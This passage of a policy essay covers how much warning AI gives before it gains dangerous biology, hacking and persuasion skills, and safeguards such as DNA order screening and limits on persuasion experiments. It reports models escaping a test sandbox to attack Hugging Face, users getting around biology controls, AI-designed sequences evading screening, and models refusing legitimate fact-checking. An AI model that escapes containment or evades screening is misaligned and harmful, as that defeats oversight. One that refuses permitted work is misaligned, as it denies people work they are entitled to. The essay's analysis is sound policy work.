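Cotra expects less, because a company could develop very general abilities through simulation and internal use before outsiders saw much of them.

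Recent events fit both views. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases, between December and August, in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of them involved research to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states routinely get around its controls, not as a sign of imminent attacks. The practice left traces in Anthropic's private records, but the public learned of some of them up to nine months later.

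The breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fits Cotra's view better. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models escaped their isolated test environment during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to attack. If they had stayed inside the test environment, outsiders might have learned of this ability much later. The case also shows that fast tests can themselves be dangerous.

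How much warning the world gives depends partly on how many real trials a skill requires. If each trial has a chance *p* of attracting attention, then

chance of at least one warning = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

for *n* independent trials. With a 10% chance per trial, 20 trials produce a warning 88% of the time. But a simulator whose results have a correlation of 0.9 with real ones could reduce those 20 trials to about four, and the chance of a warning would fall to 34%. Better simulators therefore reduce the warning as well as the wait.

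The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. An AI system can practice hacking on copies of software and leave almost no trace outside the developer's machines. A chatbot company could test persuasion on millions of users, and only its own staff would know. Deception goes unnoticed when it succeeds. The argument for early warning is strongest in biology, where learning requires goods and services from other people, who might notice.

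Disclosure rules can give outsiders some of the information they lack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some models used only inside the company, but only for the risk that they get around human oversight. Monitoring such models is also expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

### Safeguards at the point of real-world testing

A safeguard inside a chatbot affects only that chatbot's users, but when a DNA synthesis company screens its orders, the screening applies whichever AI model advised the customer. Screening works best against skills that need many rounds of practice, because the learner has to pass it every time.

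Safeguards inside models can also stop a lot of legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many had stopped harmless requests. It still blocked areas such as virology and toxicology. Turner used a group of AI agents to check facts while writing the review of biosecurity tests, but nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner checked the manuscript by hand.

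#### Screening DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If a sequence matches, an employee reviews the order before it ships.

Screening DNA orders would slow someone trying to build a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence. It would slow someone designing a new virus even more, because each new version needs a new order. It would do little against a government that makes its own DNA, or anyone who finds a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening software can also miss dangerous sequences, and Bettelheim and Owens cite researchers who warn that AI models can design sequences that evade it.

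Most customers would hardly notice the check, but people who study dangerous organisms for good reasons would face delays and paperwork. Suppose a company receives a million orders a year, ten of them malicious, and its software flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 10,000 orders to find those ten. Smaller companies would find these reviews hardest to afford, so a law that applies to all suppliers would be fairer than a voluntary scheme in which careful firms bear the cost.

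Legal requirements for screening are uneven. A 2024 American framework required it only for buyers with federal research funding. In May 2025 a presidential order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. In September 2026 Bettelheim and Owens still described American oversight of high-risk biology as a patchwork.

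#### Checking customers at automated laboratories

Some automated laboratories run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. These laboratories could supply many real biological results to an AI system or to a person without a laboratory. Their operators can verify each customer's identity and institution, have a biologist review unusual requests, and record who ordered what.

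Such checks would make it harder to collect training data on dangerous procedures, and harder for a novice to get around a lack of practical skill by hiring a robot. They wouldn't stop anyone with their own laboratory, including governments and many companies. A customer could also divide a project among several operators so that no single request looked suspicious, unless the operators shared information.

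The burden would fall mainly on people without a well-known institution behind them, such as independent researchers and founders of small companies. Customers might also object to showing their plans to a competitor's biologist. AI companies already face this problem. Anthropic, for example, lets biomedical organisations apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser biology safeguards than the public version. If laboratories and AI companies accepted the same proof of identity, researchers would have to verify themselves only once.

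Existing laws mainly regulate the material rather than the customer. In the United States, a laboratory that holds certain dangerous pathogens has to register with the government, whether people or robots do the work. Operators mostly decide for themselves how to check customers who order less dangerous experiments. This leaves a gap, because much of the skill gained in those experiments transfers to dangerous ones. The beginners in the trial worked with low-risk stand-ins, and a model could practise on the same materials.

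#### Limiting large persuasion experiments

A chatbot company could learn what has a lasting effect on people's opinions by changing its product for some users and checking their views months later. A regulator could require consent and independent review for such experiments above a certain size.

Suppose a company could experiment on up to 10,000 people without review. With two groups of 5,000, it could reliably detect a difference of about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale just after a conversation. If only a seventh of the effect lasts ten months, the company could detect a lasting difference only if it began at about 10 points. The limit would barely restrict quick feedback but would make slow feedback much harder to get. A company could weaken the limit by combining many small experiments, so the rule would have to count related experiments together.

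Rules on such experiments would be easy to evade. A company could call the experiment product testing, or collect the same information without assigning users to groups. Foreign governments and political campaigns could experiment through advertising platforms instead. A regulator would need access to company records to know that an experiment had taken place.

The limit could also block useful research. An experiment that shows how to change opinions for ten months is nearly the same as one that shows whether a chatbot is doing so by accident. Velez and colleagues needed thousands of users to find out how little effect quiet persuasion had. Requiring consent, review and publication would probably be better than a ban.

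Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, but a one-point change of opinion may not meet that standard. EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive, so companies usually need explicit consent to record them. American federal rules on human research mainly cover studies that the government funds or regulates, so they don't apply to most experiments that companies fund themselves. OpenAI's limits on political campaigning are company policy rather than law.

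### Planning around a delay of unknown length

Like slow feedback, these safeguards mostly give defenders more time. The case for using that time to build resilience is that better defences help no matter who attacks or which dangerous capability AI develops first. Stocks of protective equipment work against natural outbreaks as well as AI-assisted ones, and a hospital that can run for a week without its computers can also survive an ordinary power failure.

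OpenAI makes this case for cyber security. It says we are now in a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage. It urges governments to give defenders advanced AI and to fix old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI would gain from selling those tools. The window it describes also has little to do with slow feedback, because it comes from defenders getting strong models early. Defenders may have longer to prepare in biology, but preparation also takes longer, because vaccines need trials and factories have to be built.

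The objection to counting on this delay is that nobody knows how long it will last. Driverless cars needed more than two decades, whereas AI forecasters nearly caught up with professionals in little more than a year. A government that plans for a ten-year delay might have only two years. Governments could also use the belief that biology is slow as an excuse to put off spending.

A country can plan without knowing how long the delay will last, but the uncertainty affects which projects it should choose. Suppose the delay is equally likely to be one, three or ten years. A project that takes five years and gives no protection until it is complete has a one in three chance of being ready in time. A project that adds a fifth of its protection each year will provide 20%, 60% or 100% of it by the time AI gains the skill, for an average of 60%. DNA screening is closer to the second kind, since each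 supplier that joins closes off one more source.

Governments can also tie their plans to events instead of dates. They could agree now to expand screening when a simulator predicts the results of new cell experiments with a correlation of 0.9, or when an automated laboratory can complete a long procedure without human help. Either would remove an important part of the delay, and officials could check for both before a dangerous model appears.
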